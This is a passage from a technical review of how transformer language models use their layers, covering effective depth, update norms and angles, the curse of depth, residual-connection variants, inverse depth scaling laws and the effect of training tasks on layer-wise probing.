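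They found no sign that training a model to write long chains of reasoning makes it use more of its depth for each token. Effective depth also didn't consistently rise with task difficulty, from HellaSwag to problems from a high-school maths competition. Csordás and colleagues had reached a similar result by skipping layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much skipping that layer affected later positions, and found that the average didn't rise with the difficulty of a maths problem or the number of steps in a factual question. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small effect.

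Layers beyond the effective depth can still change the prediction at their own position, so "ineffective" is a misleading name for them. Hu and colleagues also skipped layers and found that those in the second half had much less influence on the output, but they measured this on subsequent tokens, where Csordás and colleagues found little influence too. The immediate fall in GSM8K scores after pruning suggests that some tasks depend on layers beyond the effective depth.

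## How much each layer changes the hidden state

Layers can rank differently by the length of their updates than by the angle through which they turn the hidden state. In the three-layer example at the start of the report, layer 2 made the longest update but turned the hidden state by the smallest angle.

### Length and direction

The relative norm is another name for the relative update size. With uₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁ as layer l's update, it is

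rₗ = ‖uₗ‖ / ‖hₗ₋₁‖

The turn is the angle between the hidden states before and after the layer:

θₗ = arccos(hₗ₋₁ · hₗ / (‖hₗ₋₁‖ ‖hₗ‖))

Two updates with the same relative norm can produce different turns, depending on where they point. Let cₗ be the cosine of the angle between the update and the hidden state before the layer. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. When the turn is less than 90°,

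tan θₗ = rₗ √(1 − cₗ²) / (1 + rₗcₗ)

Suppose the hidden state is (4, 0) and the layer makes one of four updates, each of length 3.

| Update | New hidden state | Relative norm | Cosine with old state | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (7, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 0° |
| (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.75 | 0 | 37° |
| (−1.8, 2.4) | (2.2, 2.4) | 0.75 | −0.6 | 47° |
| (−3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.75 | −1 | 0° |

Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive cosine to mean that the layer strengthens features already in the residual stream, a negative cosine to mean that it erases them, and a cosine of zero to mean that it writes new ones. They add that a layer can erase one feature while writing another, as in the third row, in which case the cosine would show only the erasure.

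None of these measures shows whether an update matters to the prediction. In the three-layer example, layer 1's update was the shortest, but the prediction depended on it.

Angles can also understate how much a layer changes the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' hidden states is often close to 1, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to hidden states clustering around shared directions. A large component common to all hidden states keeps the angles between them small, even if a layer completely changes the rest.

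### Even updates and a drop halfway up

In the same model, Csordás and colleagues found that relative norms stay fairly steady through the first half of the layers and fall sharply near the middle, especially for attention. They rise again in the last few layers.

The cosine similarity between a layer's update and the hidden state changes at about the same depth. It is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It becomes positive again around the middle. They interpret this as the model switching from erasing features to strengthening them.

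Relative norm drops by a similar amount in the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1. In the Qwen 3 models, later layers' contributions drop less, and in the 32B version the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, describe a more even pattern in the 24-layer Pythia-410m. They ran the model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. The first and last layers turn it by close to a right angle, while most middle layers turn it by similar small angles.

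To see how many tokens follow this pattern, they treated each token's angles as one list and used principal component analysis to plot the lists in two dimensions. The points formed two clusters. For comparison, they added two artificial lists, one with middle angles of zero and one with middle angles of 0.45 radians (about 26°). The cluster near the second list contained 99.6% of the tokens. The tokens they checked from the other 0.4% were the first tokens of documents.

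The 99.6% figure is compatible with some unevenness. A token whose angles fell from 26° to 13° halfway through the layers would still resemble the even list more than the one with zeros. The figure mainly separates tokens that the middle layers keep changing from those they hardly affect. Moderate differences in the middle also look small next to the turns of nearly 90° at both ends.

The choice between length and angle doesn't explain why Llama shows a drop and Pythia doesn't. In Llama, the relative norm falls and the cosine rises, and both changes should reduce the angle too. For example, if the relative norm fell from 0.3 to 0.15 while the cosine rose from −0.2 to 0.2, the angle would fall from about 17° to 8°.

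The difference more likely comes from the models or the texts. Llama 3.1 70B has about 170 times as many parameters as Pythia-410m and more than three times as many layers, and Csordás and colleagues tested it on ten maths problems instead of web pages. The Qwen results show that the model matters even when the text is the same. Measuring both quantities in both models on the same text would help separate the causes.

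Either pattern could coexist with the law of equi-learning, because an update of any size can lower PR.

### Why later updates turn the state less

In a pre-LN model, each layer receives a normalized input, so before training all layers produce updates of about the same expected length, while the residual stream they add to grows with each layer.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how fast the hidden state grows in a simple case where each update has length 1 and points in an independent random direction. On average, the squared lengths add up, so after L updates the hidden state has a length of about √L, and the next update has a relative norm of about 1/√L. If each update is at right angles to the hidden state, the second turns it by 45°, the 17th by 14° and the 65th by 7°.

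Training can counteract this by making later updates longer. To overwrite the stream after L layers, the next layer would need an update of length about √L. Csordás and colleagues point out that developers usually train with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so discourages this growth. Models can also lengthen updates through the learned scale in each layer's normalization, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that they do.

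Relative norms are steady in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, so updates there grow about as fast as the residual stream. Residual growth explains why it is harder for later layers to change the hidden state's direction, but it would cause a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop near the middle or the rise in the last few layers.

### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) use "the curse of depth" to mean that deeper layers contribute much less than earlier ones, though more than nothing. They argue that pre-layer normalization (pre-LN) is the root cause.

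Their argument uses a layer's derivative, which describes how small changes in its input affect its output. In a pre-LN model, this is the identity matrix, which passes every change on unaltered, plus a term for the layer's own computation. Normalization divides the hidden state by its standard deviation σ, so the second term shrinks as σ grows. For the whole stack, Sun and colleagues derive the bound

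‖∂y_L/∂x₁‖ ≤ ∏ₗ (1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²)

The left side measures how strongly the first layer's input can affect the last layer's output, and A and B are constants. If the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, the added terms shrink so quickly that the product stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many layers there are. Very deep layers then act almost like the identity. If the variance grows linearly, the bound keeps rising as layers are added.

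The conclusion therefore depends on how fast the variance grows, and Sun and colleagues prove only that the rate lies between linear and exponential. In their formula, each layer multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ. If this held exactly, σ would rise by about one half per layer, so the variance would grow quadratically and the product would have no fixed limit. The theory gives a good reason to expect deep layers to weaken, but it doesn't show that they approach the identity in practice. The evidence they give for that is from Llama 2 7B, where the measured derivatives get closer to the identity with depth.

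A layer can also be useful when its derivative is near the identity. For example, a layer that adds the same vector to every hidden state has exactly the identity as its derivative, but it can still change the prediction.

To look for the pattern in other models, they measured the distance between hidden states on 256,000 tokens of C4 as the angle between them divided by 180°, so that 1 means opposite directions. In DeepSeek-7B, the distance falls below 0.2 after layer 18. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers are within 0.2 of the layer before. In Llama 2 13B, the distance approaches zero in the last third of the network. The 26° turns of Pythia's middle layers would be about 0.14 on this scale, which is below the 0.2 mark, so layers that appear to change the hidden state by similar amounts in one study could count as weak in another.

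BERT-Large normalizes after each addition (post-LN) and shows the opposite pattern: removing deep layers hurts it more than removing early ones. But BERT also differs from the other models in its training task, so Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalization. With pre-LN, the deep layers were the most similar to their neighbours, and with post-LN, the early layers were. This is their best evidence that normalization is a cause, although both models are small.

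### LayerNorm Scaling

Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. This halves the input to layer 4 and quarters the input to layer 16. Smaller inputs tend to produce smaller updates, which slows the growth of the residual stream. In the 130-million-parameter model, the final layer's output variance reached 175 with ordinary pre-LN and about 25 with scaling.

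Scaling also lowered perplexity at every size tested. The table includes scaled initialization, an older method that starts some weights at smaller values in deeper networks.

| Parameters | Pre-LN | Pre-LN with scaled initialization | Pre-LN with LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 26.04 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | | 18.20 |
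| 1 billion | 17.02 | | 15.71 |

Scaled initialization achieves more than half of LayerNorm Scaling's gain over plain pre-LN in the two smaller models. Many developers already use scaled initialization, so LayerNorm Scaling should help them less than the comparison with plain pre-LN implies. Combining the two methods worked slightly worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, which is a 17% fall in perplexity.

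It is less clear that the gain comes from stronger deep layers. In the simple case of random updates, scaling would weaken the deep layers further. If layer l's update has length 1/√l, the stream has a length of about 2.0 after 31 layers, and layer 32 adds an update of length 0.18, for a relative norm of 0.09. Without scaling, the relative norm would be 0.18. Any strengthening of deep layers would have to come from how training adjusts the weights.

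Sun and colleagues report that, with scaling, most layers in their 130-million-parameter model were more than 0.6 from their neighbours in angular distance, and the damage from removing a single layer varied less from layer to layer. But 0.6 corresponds to 108°, and an update can turn a hidden state by more than 90° only if it is longer than the state and points against it. It would be extraordinary for most layers to change the state that much.

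Other researchers have not found the same effect. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling with three diagnostics of how much a model uses its depth and found no discernible benefit and that scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned separately at each depth. LayerNorm Scaling may well lower the loss at ordinary depths without making the layers contribute more equally.

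### Changing the residual connection

Several newer designs replace the plain running sum. Hyper-connections keep multiple residual streams. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams, writes its output back to them in learned proportions, and mixes the streams with one another. A layer can therefore write its output to a stream that other layers use less.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) limit the mixing to make training more stable. The mixing weights can't be negative, and each row and column of the mixing matrix must add up to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that use mHC.

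Attention residuals, or AttnRes, let each layer choose how much to draw on each earlier output. If v₀ is the embedding and v₁, v₂ and so on are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, the input to part l is

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ→ₗ vᵢ, for i from 0 to l − 1

In a pre-LN model, every weight α is 1. With AttnRes, a softmax computes the weights separately for each token, so they add up to 1 and adding more terms does not by itself make the input grow. Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-billion-parameter model this way on 1.4 trillion tokens and report in *Attention Residuals* that the sizes of layer outputs and gradients became more uniform across depth.

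Moonshot AI uses AttnRes in Kimi K3 and says the model trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that this figure combines the effect of AttnRes with those of a new attention method, a sparser design, and better data and training recipes.

In *DepthBench*, a more controlled comparison, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each on the same data, making deeper models narrower to keep the size constant. They measured how often skipping one layer changed a later layer's update by more than 45% of its length, and how often swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15%. The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the top three quarters of the 32-layer models.

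| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Pairs with a large skipping effect | Pairs with a large swapping effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Late layers clearly depend on one another more in the HC and AttnRes models, but their contributions aren't more equal. The angles between hidden states were larger than with pre-LN and varied more irregularly from layer to layer. With HC, removing the first layer still did far more damage than removing most later ones. Angles are harder to interpret with AttnRes because each layer receives a new mixture of earlier outputs, so the change from one hidden state to the next combines this remixing with the new layer's own output.

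The modified versions that large models use did less well. With mHC, loss was lowest at 24 layers. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that repeated mixing makes the streams too similar. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% from the other at every layer, the difference between them falls by 20% per layer, to 11% of its original size after ten layers. In their 32-layer mHC model, the streams had become nearly parallel.

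Block AttnRes saves computation by summing layer outputs within blocks and weighting only the block totals and the current partial sum. Its loss was lowest with 20 layers, at 2.715, and rose to 2.730 with 32. Until the first block was complete, the model gave almost no weight to the partial sum, so the layers in that block mostly took the embedding as input instead of building on each other's outputs. In the 32-layer model, this affected the first eight layers. Wang, Huang and colleagues used the same number of block boundaries as Kimi K3, but a model of K3's size might learn to weight its early layers differently.

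## What adding more layers buys

He and Su also used PR to compare models of different sizes, testing at least four sizes each of GPT-2, the chat version of RWKV, and Mamba. Larger models had a lower PR after both the first layer and the last. Their decay ratio was closer to 1, so each layer removed a smaller share of the remaining PR. But the last layer's PR was a smaller fraction of the first layer's, so the layers after the first removed a larger share in total.

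Under the law of equi-learning, this overall ratio is ρ^(L−1), where L is the number of layers. A deeper model can therefore have weaker layers and still achieve more in total, as in this invented pair:

| | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 48 |
| PR after layer 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Decay ratio | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Overall ratio | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| PR after the last layer | 0.72 | 0.61 |

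Each layer of the deep model removes 0.7% of the remaining PR, compared with 2% in the shallow one, but the deep model has 47 such steps instead of 11.

These trends don't isolate the effect of depth, because width generally increases too. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and hidden states with 768 entries, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,600 entries. Greater width also lowers PR slightly by chance. He and Su leave open how the decay ratio depends on depth.

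Three Mamba models would help to separate the two, because the versions with 370 million, 790 million and 1.4 billion parameters all have 48 layers but differ in width. If the law holds exactly, a model with a higher decay ratio than another of equal depth must also have a higher overall ratio, so He and Su's last two trends can't both hold among these three.

### Three accounts of what extra layers do

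Liu and colleagues compare three hypotheses about how models use depth. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those below it, perhaps going from grammar to meaning to reasoning. In procedural assembly, the layers approximate a smooth path from the embedding to the final hidden state, and extra layers divide the path into smaller, more accurate steps. In ensemble averaging, many layers estimate the same correction, and their different errors partly cancel.

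| Hypothesis | Updates in a deeper model | Directions of neighbouring updates | Part of the loss that depends on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Early layers do the same work as in a shallow model, and new layers add to it | No specific prediction | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Each update is smaller | Similar | Typically falls as 1/L³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Each update is smaller | Only weakly related | Typically falls as 1/L |

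If layers work by compositional assembly, hidden states for simple inputs should also stop changing early. Liu and colleagues' angle measurements showed this for very few tokens.

They then compared Pythia models of different depths. The average angle by which a middle layer turns the hidden state was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If each middle layer turned it by 26° in a 24-layer model, the angle would be about 13° in a 48-layer model. This is evidence against compositional assembly in the middle layers, although Pythia's deeper models are generally wider too. The first and last layers made large turns at every depth, so they may have their own fixed functions.

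Updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path. The weak correlation also limits how much of each update could be shared under ensemble averaging. Suppose each of 24 layers adds (t + eₗ)/24, where t is the shared correction and eₗ is an independent error. If the cosine between neighbouring updates is 0.1, the squared length of each error must be about nine times that of t. Averaging over 24 layers reduces the error's squared length to about 0.4 times that of t. So if this account is right, a single middle layer's update is mostly error, and the shared correction outweighs the error only when the updates are added together.

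To calibrate these signs, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks, with 6 to 48 layers and no attention, to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. The teacher's hidden state followed a smooth path when all its layers had the same weights, and an irregular path, like a random walk, when each layer's weights were independent.

Like language models, students of the irregular teacher made small, even updates that were nearly at right angles to neighbouring updates. Their depth-dependent loss fell roughly as 1/L. For students of the smooth teacher, the rate approached 1/L³ when training converged, but stayed near 1/L when the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked and training was incomplete.

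That last case weakens the argument from the loss alone. Next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked, and developers don't usually train language models until the loss stops falling, so a smooth process could also produce a 1/L loss. The weak correlation between updates is better evidence against a smooth process than the loss is.

### Why averaging gives a loss of 1/L

Suppose each layer estimates the correct final state t, and layer l's estimate is t + eₗ. For simplicity, treat these as single numbers. If the model averages the estimates, its error is

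(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)/L

If the errors have a mean of zero, a variance of σ² and no correlation with one another, the expected squared error is

(σ² + σ² + … + σ²)/L² = Lσ²/L² = σ²/L

The loss is lowest when the final state is correct, and a small error raises it in proportion to the error's square. The extra loss therefore also falls as 1/L.

The smooth path has a different exponent because shorter steps are more accurate. With L layers, each step's error is proportional to 1/L². If these errors are independent, their sum is typically proportional to √L/L², or 1/L^1.5, and the square of that sum is proportional to 1/L³.

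If the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, doubling the depth halves that part of the loss and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a 24-layer model has a loss of 2.40, of which 0.20 comes from limited depth. Doubling to 48 layers would lower the loss by 0.10, to 2.30. Doubling again to 96 would add twice as many layers but lower the loss by only 0.05, to 2.25.

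The benefit of a single extra layer shrinks even faster. If the depth term is c/L, going from L layers to L + 1 reduces it by c/(L(L + 1)). In this example, the 25th layer would reduce it by 0.008 and the 49th by about 0.002.

This can happen even though every layer within each model contributes equally. All 48 layers supply equally good estimates, but the average of those estimates has little error left for a 49th layer to remove. In their summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues compare such layers to a committee of similar experts voting, rather than a chain of specialists.

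### Fitting the loss of real models

To look for a 1/L term in language models, Liu and colleagues used published results from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, which trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the formula

loss = c_w/w^0.98 + c_L/L^1.2 + c_D/D^0.30 + E

where w is the width of the hidden state, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of width, depth or data would remove. The c's are constants. The standard errors on the exponents are 0.08 for width, 0.3 for depth and 0.01 for data.

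The formula fits the 203 data points with an average error of 0.4% and predicts held-out points equally well. Liu and colleagues had excluded the 40 points with the highest loss, most of them from early in training, because they did not follow the same power laws. Excluding more points gave similar exponents.

The depth exponent is still the least certain. Its estimate is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.8. That range includes the predicted value of 1 and excludes 3, the value for a fully trained smooth path, but it doesn't establish that the exponent is exactly 1. Counting only the layers between the first and last gives 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the prediction.

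Liu and colleagues also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data. The depth exponent averaged 1.01 and varied by only 0.02, but resampled fits should centre near the original estimate of 1.2 and have a spread similar to its standard error. Until someone explains the mismatch, the original estimate's wider range is safer.

Depth and width are also hard to separate in these data. In the Chinchilla models, depth rises roughly as width to the power 0.67, so a model twice as wide has about 59% more layers. The formula can therefore fit the total loss well and still divide it wrongly between depth and width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the formula from first principles. It leaves out terms in which width and depth interact, and these could matter in small models.

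### Width against depth

If both exponents are 1, the formula implies a best shape for a model of a given size. A transformer has about 12w²L parameters, apart from its embeddings and output matrix. Minimizing c_w/w + c_L/L while keeping w²L constant gives

w/L = c_w/(2c_L)

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion. Doubling both requires eight times as many parameters and halves both terms, so these parts of the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of model size. The Chinchilla project's exponent for model size was 0.34, close to one third.

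The three largest GPT-3 models that Liu and colleagues plotted roughly follow the proportional rule, but the Chinchilla models grow in width faster than in depth. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the developers of either family had searched for the best shape.

The formula also explains why making a model deeper can increase its loss when its size is fixed. Doubling the depth then requires dividing the width by √2, which halves the depth term but raises the width term by 41%. The net effect depends on the starting depth and width. In the *DepthBench* comparison, ordinary pre-LN models had a slightly higher loss with 32 layers than with 16, so the harm from narrowing them apparently outweighed the benefit of more layers.

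### Why layers might act as an ensemble

Liu and colleagues did not explain why training would produce layers that average their errors. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the softmax in attention is one cause. The softmax lets each layer concentrate on a few relevant tokens, so many layers can attempt the same selection.

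The experiments used simplified transformers that received a list of vectors, each with a numerical label, and had to predict a number for a new vector. In the harder of two tasks, the correct answer was the average label of the two vectors in the list most similar to the new one. The experiments compared ordinary softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw similarity scores as weights and so can't fully exclude irrelevant vectors.

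The error stopped falling after one or two layers with linear attention, but with softmax attention it kept falling towards a much lower limit, roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. In one setting, the limit was 23.1 for linear attention and 1.27 for softmax attention. The pattern held for all the distributions of vectors and labels tested in this task.

Peng and colleagues split the error into a part that averaging can remove and a part that it can't. Let A be the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C the average product of two different layers' errors. When we square the average of L errors, we get L squared terms and L(L − 1) products of different errors, all divided by L². The expected squared error is therefore

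A/L + (L − 1)C/L = C + (A − C)/L

C is the error that the layers share, and A − C measures how much their errors differ. If A is 5 and C is 1, four layers give an error of 2 and eight give 1.5, but adding more layers never brings it below 1. The earlier derivation is the case where C is 0.

The identity doesn't guarantee a 1/L law, because A and C could change as a model gets deeper. In the trained models, both C and A − C approached constants, which produced the law.

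Layers that do similar work can still complement one another. On 10,240 new lists, a one-layer model selected the right vectors slightly more accurately than a 256-layer model in its easiest cases, but much less accurately in its hardest. The one-layer model has to use the same set of attention weights for every list, while the deeper model has many sets, so some of its layers can select well where others fail.

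However, the main version of the model makes averaging almost inevitable. Every layer receives the same unchanged list, so no layer can build on another's result. The design also divides each layer's contribution by L, which makes the output exactly an average of separate predictions. The experiment shows that softmax attention makes such an average useful, but it doesn't show that a model able to combine results in sequence would average instead.

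Peng and colleagues relaxed some of these restrictions and found similar trends, though over a smaller range of depths. In one clear exception, extra depth stopped helping almost immediately when layers could update the list and the answer was the average of 16 labels. They caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models, or may not be the main one there.

### The same computation, stretched out

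If a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its hidden states should be hard to predict from those of a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two Qwen2.5 models, one with 28 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 48 layers and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map from the small model's hidden states to the large model's and measured the error relative to the length of the target vector.

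The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer a quarter of the way up the small model best matched one about a quarter of the way up the large model. If the large model had first repeated the small model's work and then added to it, layer 7 of the small model would have matched layer 7 of the large one, and the large model's top layers would have had no good match. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model mostly spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps.

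This agrees with the shrinking angles in Pythia, but it comes from only one pair of models. The error measure also gives most weight to the largest components of the hidden state, so a new computation that wrote only a small vector could matter a great deal to the prediction without making the map much worse. Layers at the same relative depth can therefore match best without matching completely.

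Extra depth may still improve performance. Csordás and colleagues also fitted a regression to the benchmark scores of 132 base models, with depth, hidden-state width and feed-forward width as predictors. Deeper models scored higher even after the regression accounted for both widths. But the regression did not include the amount or quality of training data, and deeper models may have had better data.

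### Computations that need depth

A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take before it produces a token when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a model reads that Ann's teacher is Ben and Ben's teacher is Cara, and must answer who taught Ann's teacher. The straightforward method needs one layer to retrieve Ben and a later one to retrieve Cara. The model could not retrieve Cara just by averaging many attempts at the first step.

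Peng and colleagues' easier task, in which the model had to copy the label of the matching vector, shows how depth can add such steps. With linear attention, each additional layer let the model multiply once more by the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary. Using the square of this matrix therefore required two layers. The error kept falling with depth, as the model learned the strongest patterns within a few layers but needed many more to learn the weaker ones.

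With softmax attention, one layer solved the same task completely. A computation that needs many layers of one design may need only one layer of another, so the value of depth depends on what each layer can do.

Liu and colleagues also found signs of dependent steps in a language model. They gave Pythia 12B the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle", and corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model failed. They then restored one hidden state at a time from a normal run. Restoring a state helped in two distinct groups of layers. Liu and colleagues interpret the earlier group as retrieving facts about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting "Seattle".

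They suggest that a model may have a limited number of such groups, each doing a different job, with averaging among the layers in each group. Adding layers would then mainly enlarge the groups. This would explain how the loss can fall as 1/L even with some composition, but a single example can't show how common the arrangement is.

Recurrent-depth models run the same layers repeatedly, which allows more steps without more weights. Csordás and colleagues compared MoEUT, a 244-million-parameter model of this kind, with a standard transformer, after training both on arithmetic. They replaced individual hidden states with uninformative averages to see how deep in the network each token still mattered. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer, and in all the models they trained from scratch, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. They had not found this in pretrained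 Llama models.

Greater use of depth did not always mean better answers. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT got 63% right when it was trained only to predict answers, compared with 48% for the standard transformer. When both were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT got 36% and the standard transformer 41%. The evidence about depth is only suggestive because it comes from inspecting four examples by hand.

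Peng and colleagues see another possible use for recurrence. If most layers only average out errors, a model that reuses its layers might keep much of the benefit with fewer parameters. But averaging works only when the errors differ. A layer that processed the same input twice would make the same error twice, so A would equal C and the second pass would not help. Reusing layers would help only to the extent that each pass changes the hidden state enough for the next pass to make different errors.

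## Whether the pattern depends on the training task

All 20 models in He and Su's main results were trained to predict the next token. He and Su also probed BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three older models trained on other tasks. The law of equi-learning appeared faintly in BERT and RoBERTa and not at all in T5. He and Su suggest this may be evidence for next-token prediction as a training task.

### One sentence, three tasks

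Next-token prediction, masked language modeling and span corruption all hide part of a text and train the model to supply it, but they differ in which part they hide.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | We love physics because it | explains |
| Masked language modeling | We love ____ because it explains the stars | physics |
| Span corruption | We love (gap 1) it explains (gap 2) | gap 1: physics because; gap 2: the stars |

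In next-token prediction, every position provides a training example, so attention must not reach later positions. In masked language modeling, the loss covers only the masked tokens, which are hidden from the model, so attention can run in both directions.

BERT's training selects 15% of tokens for prediction. It replaces 80% of these with a blank and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged.

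T5, which was trained on span corruption, has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes text with spans removed, and the decoder generates the missing spans one token at a time. Each decoder layer also uses the encoder's output through an extra step called cross-attention.

### The tests on BERT, RoBERTa and T5

He and Su first used the hidden states of each model to predict the index of the next token, as in their main tests. They then changed the target to the tokens each model was trained to recover. Since only 15% of tokens are masked, they used seven times as much text to get a similar number of examples.

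| Model | Predicting the next token | Predicting the model's own training target |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | No law | Noisy law |
| RoBERTa | No law | Noisy law |
| T5 | No law | No law |

They report no correlations for these tests, so the difference between a noisy law and none is a judgment from the plots.

The failures in the middle column are hard to interpret. Unless the researcher blocks BERT's attention to later tokens, the hidden state for "love" can copy information from the next token, "physics". The regression then measures how well each layer preserves a neighbouring token rather than how well it predicts an unseen one.

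He and Su attribute the noise in BERT and RoBERTa to the mixture of blanks, random tokens and unchanged tokens. This is plausible, because PR combines cases that require different computation. The earliest layers can identify an unchanged token, since it is already in the input, but the model has to infer a blanked-out token from context.

For T5, they suggest that the decoder's input is often incoherent and that cross-attention complicates learning. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) also describes cross-attention as a difficulty in probing encoder-decoder models. Even the first decoder layer can use the encoder's finished output, so a decoder layer's number doesn't indicate how much processing came before it.

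### From the law to a better training task

He and Su conclude that whether the law emerges depends critically on the training task, and that more natural tasks may help it appear. This counts in favor of next-token prediction only if the task caused the difference and a model is better when its layers follow the law.

The first premise is uncertain because the models also differ in other ways. BERT and RoBERTa normalize after each residual addition, while nearly all the others normalize before each sublayer (pre-LN). BERT and T5 also number their vocabularies by methods other than byte pair encoding, which He and Su think may be important for the law.

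GPT-1 helps to rule out age and the lack of pre-LN as explanations for BERT's noise. Like BERT, it dates from 2018 and isn't a pre-LN model, yet its correlation reaches −0.997 on BookCorpus. But He and Su probed BERT on the scientific papers in peS2o, where GPT-1's correlation is −0.972, so some of BERT's noise could come from the text.

RWKV and Mamba follow the law without using attention, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one architecture. However, both were also trained on next-token prediction. He and Su didn't test whether the law holds when the same architecture is trained on a different task.

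The second premise has little support in language models. Shi and colleagues found that small classifiers tended to be most accurate when their layers contributed evenly, but nobody has shown that this holds for language models or for comparisons between tasks.

Direct comparisons also show that no training task is best overall. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters with the same architecture on the same 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on classification, question answering and search. Masked training generally worked better, especially for classifying texts and answering questions. Next-token training gave better results early in training, and it matched or beat masked training at labelling individual tokens. For a fixed amount of training,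 starting with next-token prediction and switching to masked prediction worked better than masked prediction alone.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that masked models were better at classification and search, while next-token models were better at generating text. Next-token prediction may dominate simply because most developers want models that generate text.

### What hidden states lose and gain with depth

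The training task also affects which information is kept from layer to layer. He and Su found that PR rises with depth for the previous and current tokens and falls for the next two tokens, but they tested this only in models trained on next-token prediction.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, had already compared training tasks under much closer control. They trained six-layer transformers on next-token prediction, masked language modeling and translation, with the same data, layer design and starting weights. For translation, they examined the encoder. The findings held when they repeated the experiments with different datasets and random starting weights.

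To estimate how much a hidden state reveals about a token, they collected 5 million hidden states from each layer for the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They grouped these into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the token. The cluster tells "is" from "are" if the two words fall into separate clusters, but the measure misses some of that information if they share clusters.

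| Training task | Information about the current token | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Falls with depth | Rises with depth |
| Masked language modeling | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers | Rises with depth |
| Translation | Falls only slightly | Not measured, because the encoder predicts no token directly |

In the masked model, a position can regain information from other positions through attention, so the recovery doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. Voita and colleagues describe the model as first encoding the context and then reconstructing the token.

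The next-token results agree with He and Su's and are useful independent evidence, because renumbering the vocabulary would not change the mutual information. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from clusters can be unreliable, so they also checked which hidden states lay closest together. In the next-token model, neighbouring hidden states became less likely to have the same previous token and more likely to have the same next one.

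But the same model first gained information about the grammar of the preceding words and lost it only in higher layers. In the masked model, information about adjacent tokens increased up to the second layer and then declined. If BERT behaves similarly, a regression that predicts the next token would improve and then get worse across the layers, which would explain why He and Su found no straight line for BERT.

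Voita and colleagues didn't test whether each layer contributes equally, and six layers would be too few for a demanding test. They think next-token prediction may be a poor choice for pretraining because the model discards information about the past and can't see the future. He and Su found the same loss of past information but take the law as possible support for next-token prediction. A model that only has to produce the next token may not need the discarded information, but a classifier built on its hidden states might.

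### Compression in the middle layers

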